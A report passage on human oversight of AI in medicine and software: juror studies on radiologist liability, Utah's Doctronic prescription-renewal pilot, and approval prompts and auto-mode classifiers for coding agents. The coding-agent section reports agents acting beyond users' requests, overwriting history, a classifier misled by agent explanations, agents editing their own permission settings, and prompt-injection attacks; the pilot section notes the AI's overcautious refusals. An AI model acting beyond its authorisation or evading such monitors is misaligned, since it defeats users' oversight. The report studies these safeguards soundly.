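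Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how juries might treat the radiologist. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, gave 652 US adults versions of a case in which a radiologist missed a bleed in the brain. Nonalgorithmic reports these results:

| What the jurors read about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
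|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% |
| The AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI had flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The radiologist's mistake looked worse to jurors when the AI had been right. That is reasonable up to a point, because she rejected a warning. But the warning was much weaker evidence if half of such warnings are false, and jurors took this into account when someone told them. A hospital that measures its software's false-alarm rate therefore helps its doctors in court and in the clinic.

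In a second study by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when she had also read it before seeing the flag. Jurors evidently value an independent first reading. But in the experiments on heart sounds and written diagnoses, forming a view first gave little protection against a wrong AI, so a workflow that helps doctors in court won't necessarily make them more accurate. The second reading also takes time, so the hospital again faces the problem of caseload.

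These percentages are a rough guide to real verdicts because the participants read a summary, while a real jury hears expert witnesses and must agree on a verdict. The comparison between groups is more reliable than any single percentage.

The experiments and Utah's presumption also deal with opposite mistakes. The radiologist in Bernstein's study missed a bleed that the AI had found, whereas the presumption protects a clinician who acts on a wrong AI output. Together, the presumption and the jurors' reactions would add to the legal pressure, described earlier, to agree with the AI. A doctor who overrides a correct AI would not have the presumption on her side, and jurors would judge her more harshly than if the hospital had no AI. Utah could correct the imbalance by extending the presumption to clinicians who override an AI and record a sound reason at the time.

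### Whether the reviewer ends up with the blame

Ben Green (2022) makes a more basic objection to such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, so the oversight gives faulty algorithms undeserved legitimacy. It also shifts responsibility from the officials and companies that chose an algorithm to the front-line worker who failed to correct it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

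PxDx illustrates the danger. The medical director named on Van Terheyden's letter had not designed the list. Other people at Cigna had decided what belonged on it and how the company would handle the claims it flagged. A law that only required a doctor to be responsible for each denial would have made her answer for their decisions.

One answer is to put duties on the institution as well as the reviewer, as the newer rules try to do. Article 14 starts with the system's design. Utah's draft makes those who control a directive or autonomous system liable, and it treats clinicians' review as not having happened if the hospital gave them too little time. This approach answers the complaint about blame well. It is weaker on Green's other point, that people often miss errors even with enough time, because none of these rules requires evidence that a particular reviewer improves a particular system.

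Green's remedy would require that evidence. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and present research showing that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and evidence. For a hospital, this could mean testing clinicians on past cases with and without the software, including some in which the software is wrong. A small clinic could not afford to test every tool, but a manufacturer could run the tests once for many clinics, much as it already tests the software's accuracy.

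A named reviewer also gives the patient somebody to question, which an anonymous list does not, but this supports the right to an appeal more than it supports a signature on the first decision. Two doctors at Cigna signed the refusal of Van Terheyden's claim, and he got his money back because an outside doctor eventually read his record.

Utah's approach also creates an incentive that undermines it. A company whose software acts alone needs an agreement with the state, submits to audits and can be sued as a provider. If the company adds a clinician who approves each output, the software may count as assistive and avoid all three requirements. The cheapest way to comply is to add a clinician who approves outputs very quickly. Whether the law prevents this will depend on how strictly the state enforces the exclusion for overloaded reviewers. Regulators would have evidence of how quickly clinicians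 work, because electronic approvals normally carry a time stamp. ProPublica obtained its figures from records that Cigna already kept, including monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases each doctor had cleared.

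## Prescription renewals in Utah, from checked to unchecked

Doctronic, an AI company, already runs a prescription-renewal service under the kind of state agreement that Utah's draft law would require. Since January 2026, its chatbot has processed renewals for Utah residents at $4 each. In the first stage, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews renewals after they have gone out, and in the third, a physician checks only a sample. Most of the systems described so far keep the same human check for as long as they run, but Doctronic and the state plan to remove theirs in stages if the results are good enough, so it matters how much the early results can show.

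Utah was the first state to approve a programme that lets an AI legally take part in decisions on prescription renewals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The state approved it through its "regulatory sandbox", which allows officials to suspend particular rules while a company tests a product.

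### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out each step. Doctronic and the state signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

Suppose a man in rural Utah takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and has no refills left. He opens Doctronic's website, which tells him he is dealing with an AI and explains how to complain to the state. An outside service confirms his identity. He then photographs his pill bottle, and the software reads the drug, the dose and the name on the label. If it can't match the label to him, the process stops and he gets an email address for technical support.

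If the label matches, the software looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national network that records which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician. Otherwise the chatbot asks him what he takes the drug for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires.

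The software compares the patient's answers with clinical guidelines. If they fit, it approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It escalates the case to a Utah-licensed physician if the answers conflict, fall outside the guidelines or suggest a complication. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that an AI produced the renewal and can send it to a Doctronic physician if they have doubts.

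The agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for escalation but gives no numbers, and it doesn't require the system to report a calibrated confidence. Escalation also depends on what the system can find out. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes a critique by four researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." In the clinic imagined at the start of this report, the model read the patient's kidney test from his record. Doctronic's chatbot may have only what the patient tells it, and failing kidneys often cause no symptoms that a patient could report.

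### What the AI may not renew

The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) lists the other exclusions: controlled substances (drugs with a risk of abuse), injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. About 190 common drugs remain, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression.

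The laboratory exclusion is looser than it sounds. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust by blood test, and metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum itself calls kidney results relevant. The memorandum nevertheless argues that the list already leaves out the drugs for which a full medical record matters most. It also proposes new rules for several drugs that were on the list:

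| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, against blood clots | Ask about bleeding before every refill and escalate any "yes"; require current laboratory results and a physician visit at about day 90 |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |
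| Prednisone, a steroid | Never renew short courses automatically; require a physician visit at day 60 for long-term use |

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, confirms that one drug has been removed from the list. The proposals followed public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, four months after the launch. A physician was still approving every renewal during those months, so the state had time to correct the list before the AI could approve renewals on its own.

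The Office also considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or offer a free video visit. It decided that Doctronic need only recommend these steps and note why a patient declines. It argued that a firm requirement would shut out many of the people the service might help most, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider. The Office concedes in its memorandum that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. Its main defence is that pharmacists, telehealth companies and doctors covering for colleagues often renew prescriptions with no more information than Doctronic has.

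### The three phases

| Phase | What a physician reviews | When | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal for the first 250 patients | Before it goes to the pharmacy | Human in the loop |
| 2 | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | After it has gone | Human on the loop |
| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month | After they have gone | Human on the loop for the sample, full autonomy for the rest |

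In every phase, a physician still decides the cases that the AI escalates.

Reports differ on the count. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, gives 250 renewals per drug class, and Nonalgorithmic gives 250 requests per class. Drug Topics (2026) gives 250 requests in total, while *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives 250 patients. The signed agreement sets the count at "the first 250 patients" and doesn't mention drug classes when it defines the phases. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so a later count by class is possible.

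Reaching 250 does not end phase one automatically. Doctronic must first demonstrate consistent safety, officials wrote in an April 2026 letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Seven months after the launch, or about August, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which also describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. That would be much weaker than the agreement requires, because nobody would look at the other 90% of renewals.

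The move to phase two matters more for some drugs than for others. If a physician finds a mistake two days after the AI renews lisinopril, she can usually phone the patient before the mistake does much harm. But a patient who takes a blood thinner together with a new painkiller could bleed within those two days.

The agreement also protects clinicians from discipline for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as they don't deal with the patient directly. From phase two onwards, a prescription could therefore go out under the name of a physician who had not seen the case. Cigna's denial letters carried a doctor's name in much the same way, although Doctronic must tell the pharmacist that an AI was responsible.

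### Why the agreement rates differ

Doctronic's supporters and critics cite figures from 69% to 99% for how often the AI and doctors agree. Most come from the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, and the results appeared in May. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When the first physician didn't agree, she asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's decisions not to renew and called the rest overly cautious.

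The next table applies these percentages to 1,000 cases, assuming that the 69% covers all the cases the AI did not renew.

| AI's recommendation | Physicians' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Don't renew | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Don't renew | Physician called it overly cautious | 87 |

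The first physician therefore agreed with the AI in 848 of 1,000 cases, or about 85%. That is a fairer summary than 91% or 97%, because those figures exclude every case the AI declined to renew.

The 97% agreement rate is also biased upward because the second physician reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap between 91% and 97% to the disagreement expected between any two reviewers, which is probably part of the explanation. But second physicians withheld approval from about a third of the questioned renewals, whereas first physicians withheld it from only 9% of all renewals. Unless the second physicians were following the first, some of the questioned renewals had a real problem.

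The figure of more than 99% dates from before the launch. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson gave it to reporters as the share of cases in which the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors'. It probably comes from a company study that Doctronic cited in its application to the state. In that study, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care video visits. Urgent care mostly involves new, short-lived complaints, so the result is weak evidence of how well the AI can judge whether a patient should stay on a heart drug for another three months.

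The most recent figures are less flattering. According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. Doctronic reported these figures to the state, and the radio station KUER published them on 22 October after the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them. If the AI had recommended renewal for 72% of all requests, it would have done so for about 1,670, so the 72% presumably covers only requests that reached a full assessment. Others may have ended earlier because the patient gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that isn't on the list.

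A low completion rate limits the benefit, because a patient whose request fails still has to find a doctor and may have lost time trying. It is not dangerous in itself, and may mean that the early checks are strict.

Both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern in 13 of the renewals that reviewers examined. If reviewers examined about 600, that is roughly 2%, close to the 3% that neither physician endorsed in the earlier data. Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement and no adverse events. The state has begun to check the company's results, using ten volunteer clinicians.

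### What 250 clean reviews prove

Suppose 250 reviews turn up no serious error, meaning a renewal that could badly injure the patient. The state reported roughly this result about three months after the launch. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, records no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk".

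Let *r* be the true share of renewals that contain a serious error, and *n* the number of reviews. If errors occur independently, the chance that all *n* reviews are clean is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, 250 reviews would still all be clean about 8% of the time. Statisticians usually rule out a rate only if it would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *r*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −3. For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*, so

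***r* ≈ 3/*n***

This shortcut is called the rule of three. Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic's founders expected the system could serve tens of thousands of patients in its first year, so the last column applies each limit to 20,000 renewals.

| Reviews with no serious error | Highest error rate not ruled out | Serious errors in 20,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 240 |
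| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 48 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a state that removed the advance check after 250 clean reviews could not rule out a rate as high as one serious error in every 83 renewals.

The limits are much weaker for any single drug. If 2% of renewals are for rivaroxaban, 250 reviews will include about five for that drug. Five reviews without an error rule out only error rates above 45%, and the 25 expected by the end of phase two would rule out only rates above 11%. So it matters whether the state counts by patient or by drug class. The agreement sorts its list into at least nine classes, so 250 reviews in each would take more than 2,000 reviews but, if none found an error, would lower the limit to 1.2% for every class, including the blood thinners.

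The rule also assumes that the reviewing physician recognises every serious error. If she misses half of them, 250 reviews provide only as much evidence as 125, and the limit rises to 2.4%. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come straight back to renew a second or third drug. This also weakens the evidence, because several renewals for one patient provide less information than the same number for different patients.

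The software also has to stay the same. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many of its refusals too cautious. That may be good for patients, but the added renewals would be ones the AI would previously have refused, and the earlier clean reviews include none of those. After such a change, the count should start again, at least for the new group.

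Physicians would find problems slowly in phase three. Suppose the AI renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and 0.24% of them contain a serious error, which is about five a month. A physician who reviews 10% of renewals would come across one of these errors about every two months on average, and one who reviews 5% would come across one about every four months. In those four months, about 20 patients would have received a renewal with a serious error.

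### Agreement and safety

Doctronic's physicians judge each renewal from the information the AI collected. If the man on lisinopril has failing kidneys and doesn't know it, the AI will renew his tablets, the physician will probably agree, and the case will count as a success. A physician who had the man's blood results might refuse the same renewal, so a high rate of agreement can mean that the AI and the physician lack the same facts.

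The reviewer's agreement may not be independent either. The experiments with heart sounds and mammograms showed that doctors who see a machine's answer often adopt it. Doctronic could measure this effect with little extra work by hiding the AI's recommendation from some reviewers and comparing their decisions with those of reviewers who saw it.

The state's slides report that physicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. This is better evidence than a bare percentage because it accounts for disagreement among doctors. It suggests that the AI's decisions fall within the ordinary range of medical practice. But ordinary practice is a modest standard for renewals. The Office's own memorandum describes clinicians approving refills from a queue with little individual review when they cover for colleagues.

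Disagreement doesn't prove danger, either. Agreement rates count wrongly refused and wrongly approved renewals equally, though their harms can differ. If the AI refuses a safe renewal, a patient may run out of blood-pressure tablets, which could harm him more than a renewal approved despite an outdated kidney test.

To measure safety, researchers would have to follow patients after the renewal, count falls, bleeds, hospital admissions and missed doses, and compare the results with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way. Complaints are a poor substitute. If a patient faints six weeks after a renewal because his dose is now too high, neither he nor the emergency doctor is likely to report it to Doctronic. The state plans to track health outcomes in later phases. The Office wrote in the spring that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock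 service and help in several languages.

### Access against reassessment

Utah's case for the pilot is that people miss doses because renewals are hard to get. The Office's memorandum cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed contributes to about 125,000 US deaths a year and costs $100–300 billion. According to Doctronic's application, all but five of Utah's counties have areas short of primary-care physicians. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI could renew a prescription in minutes.

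Online renewals could not prevent all of the 125,000 deaths. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting a prescription. If the deaths divide in the same proportion, that would be 37,500. His 30% also includes people who can't afford the medicine. Still, preventing even a small fraction of the 37,500 deaths would be valuable.

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of dose, side effects and interactions, without which patients may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

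The state refused the next day. The heads of its licensing division and its AI office replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every refill. This is a good answer to the charge that patients were in danger in April, but a weak one to the board's main objection, because the pilot is meant to remove that physician review. The officials also promised that phase two would not start until phase one had shown consistent safety, and the state can modify or cancel the pilot at any time. They have since set up a joint working group with the board and asked it to help assess about 40 proposals for further pilots.

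The board compares the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient, while the Office compares it with a hurried approval from a queue, or no renewal at all. Each comparison is right for some patients. Those who would otherwise have seen their own doctor lose a check-up, while those with no doctor gain a supply of tablets and are asked some questions about side effects. The pilot's overall effect depends on how many patients from each group use it, which the Office says it does not know. Patients' reasons for declining to share their records may provide the first evidence, because "I have no doctor" is one of the options.

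National physicians' groups want a doctor to stay involved. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, responded to the pilot by warning that AI "without physician input" poses serious risks to patients and physicians, Axios reports. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, had already said in a 2024 policy paper that AI should complement clinicians' decisions, not replace them. Phase one is compatible with both positions, but phase three probably isn't.

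Individual clinicians are wary too. In the June 2026 survey described earlier, fewer than a quarter of prescribers supported AI renewals without sign-off even in the easiest cases, and hardly any did for high-risk drugs. The state's approved list included some high-risk drugs, although its proposed rules for blood thinners would require a physician's involvement at set intervals.

The respondents also disagreed with how Utah decides when the AI must escalate. Very few wanted the AI's maker to have primary responsibility for the threshold, but in Utah, Doctronic wrote the escalation rules and the state approved them. Doctronic charges for renewals, so it has a commercial reason to loosen the rules. The state could address the respondents' concern by requiring an independent clinical board to approve any change that lets the AI renew more prescriptions on its own.

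### Licensing an AI as a provider

The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, for up to 12 more, so Utah needs a longer-term arrangement. The state's slides list options including permanent supervision by physicians, clinical trials, and a licence that an AI would earn after FDA evaluation and a monitored "digital residency".

The FDA's role is unsettled. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives regard the AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts believe it now falls under the FDA's authority, and the executives would not tell the newspaper whether they had sought the agency's permission. By comparison, the maker of IDx-DR had to test it on 900 patients against an independent standard before the FDA let it work without a doctor's reading. Doctronic's own physicians instead review live cases, and the state's volunteers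 check later. Becker's *Physicians react to White House AI push* reports, however, that in June the federal government announced its support for the Utah experiment and said it was working on a regulatory path for independent AI physicians.

The Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, wants states to license AI systems as a new type of health-care provider. The August version of its model bill, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would require these providers to carry malpractice cover equivalent to a doctor's. The institute argues that an AI service cannot bill insurers without a licence, so companies must charge patients directly, which excludes poorer people. Under its plan, a new system would first spend two years on a provisional licence with strict supervision.

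An earlier version, the Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), would give control of the licence to a separate Board of Autonomous Medical Practice, made up of technologists and clinicians. The board would have to decide each complete application within 90 days, and any rule restricting what AI may do or limiting entry to the market would need a two-thirds vote. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* would set up a board of the same name.

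Two years of supervision would be a longer test than Utah's first 250 patients, and compulsory insurance would give injured patients someone to claim compensation from. The two-thirds rule is harder to defend, because evidence of rare harm emerges slowly and is usually ambiguous at first, as the rule of three shows. A board may therefore have good reason to restrict a system before two thirds of its members feel sure. Physicians and nurses quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, published by AFT, a union that represents health workers, object to letting licensed software replace clinicians at all.

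Other critics accept licensing in principle but want a higher standard. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts told Perrone they don't oppose AI prescribing but think an AI should have to meet requirements as rigorous as a doctor's training and exams. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes how this might work, with a licensed AI that would retake updated tests every year and that each hospital could switch off if its local results fell below a set standard.

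An annual test suits doctors because their abilities usually change slowly. A company can change its software for every patient overnight, so a licence would also have to require a new test, and perhaps a return to advance review, after each substantial update.

Utah has been more cautious with its next prescribing pilot. In October it authorised an AI system to issue first-time prescriptions for acne, but doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). The state also announced outside evaluators for its new health-care pilots (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). Independent evaluation from the start would avoid one weakness of the Doctronic data, which is that only the company's own physicians judged whether its software was ready to work without them.

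## Software agents that ask permission before acting

A coding agent is a program that carries out plain-language requests, such as "fix the login error", by reading files, changing code and running commands on the developer's computer. Two widely used ones are Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex. Unlike Doctronic, which needs the state's agreement before it can stop having a physician approve each renewal, companies that make coding agents can stop requiring a person to approve each action without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic began making this change in August 2026.

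### What the user sees

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes what Claude Code may do without asking. In manual mode, the agent reads files freely but stops before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network. The user then sees a prompt with a short description, such as "Run the test suite", and the exact command, and nothing runs until she answers. She can approve the command once, approve it and similar commands from then on, or refuse and add a note about what to do instead.

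When a user tells Claude Code to stop asking about a command, it saves a rule that also applies to later sessions on the same project. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Anthropic's documentation warns that these rules match the text of a command, not what the command does. A rule against `git push`, which uploads code, does not block the same command written slightly differently. A rule that allows every Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

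Whether Codex needs permission depends mainly on where an action takes place. It runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the computer's operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can normally read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder without asking. It needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network.

### Which steps can be undone

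Suppose a developer asks an agent to stop a clinic's booking website from sending patients duplicate reminders. The agent finds the faulty code, corrects it and tests it. It then deletes the duplicates waiting in the live database and publishes the new version, both of which require network access.

| Step | Can the developer undo it? | Claude Code, manual mode | Codex, usual settings |
|---|---|---|---|
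| Read the code | Nothing to undo | Runs | Runs |
| Edit the faulty file | Yes, if an earlier version is saved | Asks | Runs |
| Run the tests | Usually nothing to undo | Asks | Runs |
| Delete the duplicates | Only from a backup | Asks | Asks |
| Publish the new version | Partly; reminders already sent stay sent | Asks | Asks |

Claude Code asks for permission four times, while Codex asks only at the two steps that are hard to undo. Codex's approach fits the rule that the need for approval should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, because a bad edit does little harm if the developer can restore the file.

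Whether a developer can restore a file depends on version control, software that keeps earlier versions of a project. Codex therefore recommends read-only access for the agent in folders without version control. The same command can also be harmless or destructive depending on the state of the project. For example, `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last recorded version, which does no harm if the developer has recorded all her work but may destroy an afternoon's work if she hasn't.

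Few of the actions that software agents take are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and classed 0.8% as irreversible. Emailing a customer is one example. An agent that asked permission only before irreversible actions would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions. Claude classified each action separately, so the figure may understate the danger of certain sequences. Reading a password does no damage by itself, but the agent could later send it to someone.

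Agents should also ask before taking some reversible actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents may edit project files freely but must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder. One reason is that an agent could otherwise edit its own settings to change what it needs permission for. The user could undo that edit, but by then the agent might have used its new permissions to do something irreversible.

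### Why frequent prompts lose their value

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those approvals were probably right, so the rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, and it doesn't measure how many prompts users should have refused.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed approval. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused 7. If all of these decisions were correct, a user answering the requests herself would approve about 102 for each one she should refuse. At ten seconds a request, that would take her about 17 minutes.

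She might approve it anyway. If *q* is the share of prompts she should refuse and *s* is the share of those she does refuse, she answers an average of 1/(*qs*) prompts for each dangerous action she stops. The table uses *q* = 7/720.

| Share of dangerous prompts she catches | Prompts answered per dangerous action stopped |
|---|---|
| 100% | 103 |
| 50% | 206 |
| 13.6% | 756 |
| 5% | 2,057 |

The last two rates come from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

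Approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "yes" without reading, could explain the fall from 17% to 5%. It does not explain the initial 17% well, because more than four in five testers approved the command even early on. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and some may not have understood the command. Developers working on their own projects may do better.

Rarity alone can't explain why developers miss dangerous prompts, because cancers are even rarer among screening mammograms and radiologists still find most of them. Radiologists read mammograms to look for cancer, while developers answer prompts so they can get on with something else. A mammogram may also show the cancer itself, whereas a prompt shows only the command and not its effect.

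*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

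Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions this way than those who had not (70% against 43%). The survey relies on volunteers' own accounts, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general.

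Many users avoid some prompts by granting permission in advance. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some commands. At least 43% of those users had a rule as broad as "any Python program". A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. Asking about every action can therefore leave users less protected than asking rarely.

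For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. They also recommend that prompts make clear whether an action can be undone. Users should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action, they add, because if a user refuses one command for deleting reminders, the agent may try another that does the same thing.

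### From approving steps to supervising the task

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy covers a period when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

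Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but most of the interruptions were probably not about safety. The most common reasons were that the agent needed technical context or a correction (32%) and that it was slow or doing too much (17%). Preventing harm was not among the five reasons listed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, however, 34% of developers said they intervened when the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, compared with 65% who did so when it had misunderstood the task.

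Claude Code also pauses on its own to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, it did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to request approval or confirmation. These stops resemble deferral in medical AI, and they are useful only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

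Users seem to give more thought to a plan than to a single command. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. The higher rate doesn't prove that they notice more dangers, because users may reject a sound plan just to change a detail. But a plan shows them the purpose of the work in plain language, and they can change direction before the agent has done anything.

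### Automatic screening

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, sends most commands to a second AI model, called a classifier, for approval instead of asking the user. Reading files and editing them inside the project usually need no check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company originally showed the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but withheld the agent's explanations, so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to allow a bad action.

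The classifier works in two passes. The first is quick and errs towards blocking. The second is slower and reconsiders only what the first flagged.

| Error | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed, of 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

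The second pass removes about 95% of the needless blocks but lets through more dangerous actions. The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

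When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. It often finds one, so the user may never have to decide about the risky action. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

Codex offers a similar option, Auto-review, for actions that would leave the sandbox. In the sample of 10,000 actions, Auto-review refused seven. The agent found an alternative after four of these refusals and stopped for the user after three. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that Auto-review reduces stops about 200-fold overall. In their tests, it caught 90.3% of simulated actions that went beyond the user's request and 99.3% of simulated attacks in which hidden instructions told the agent to run malicious code or send data out. Unlike Claude Code's original classifier, it has access to the agent's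 messages and tool output, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This gives it more context but also exposes it to more text that might mislead it. The companies used different tests, so their percentages don't show which design is better.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August. According to its current documentation, auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except that organisations using the settings for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

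### Whether the change makes users safer

The tester experiment provides the strongest support for the change. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed, so they added almost nothing by the earlier test of whether a person improves on the machine. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943, but it would also have restored every prompt.

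Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also ran or commissioned most of these comparisons for a product it sells.

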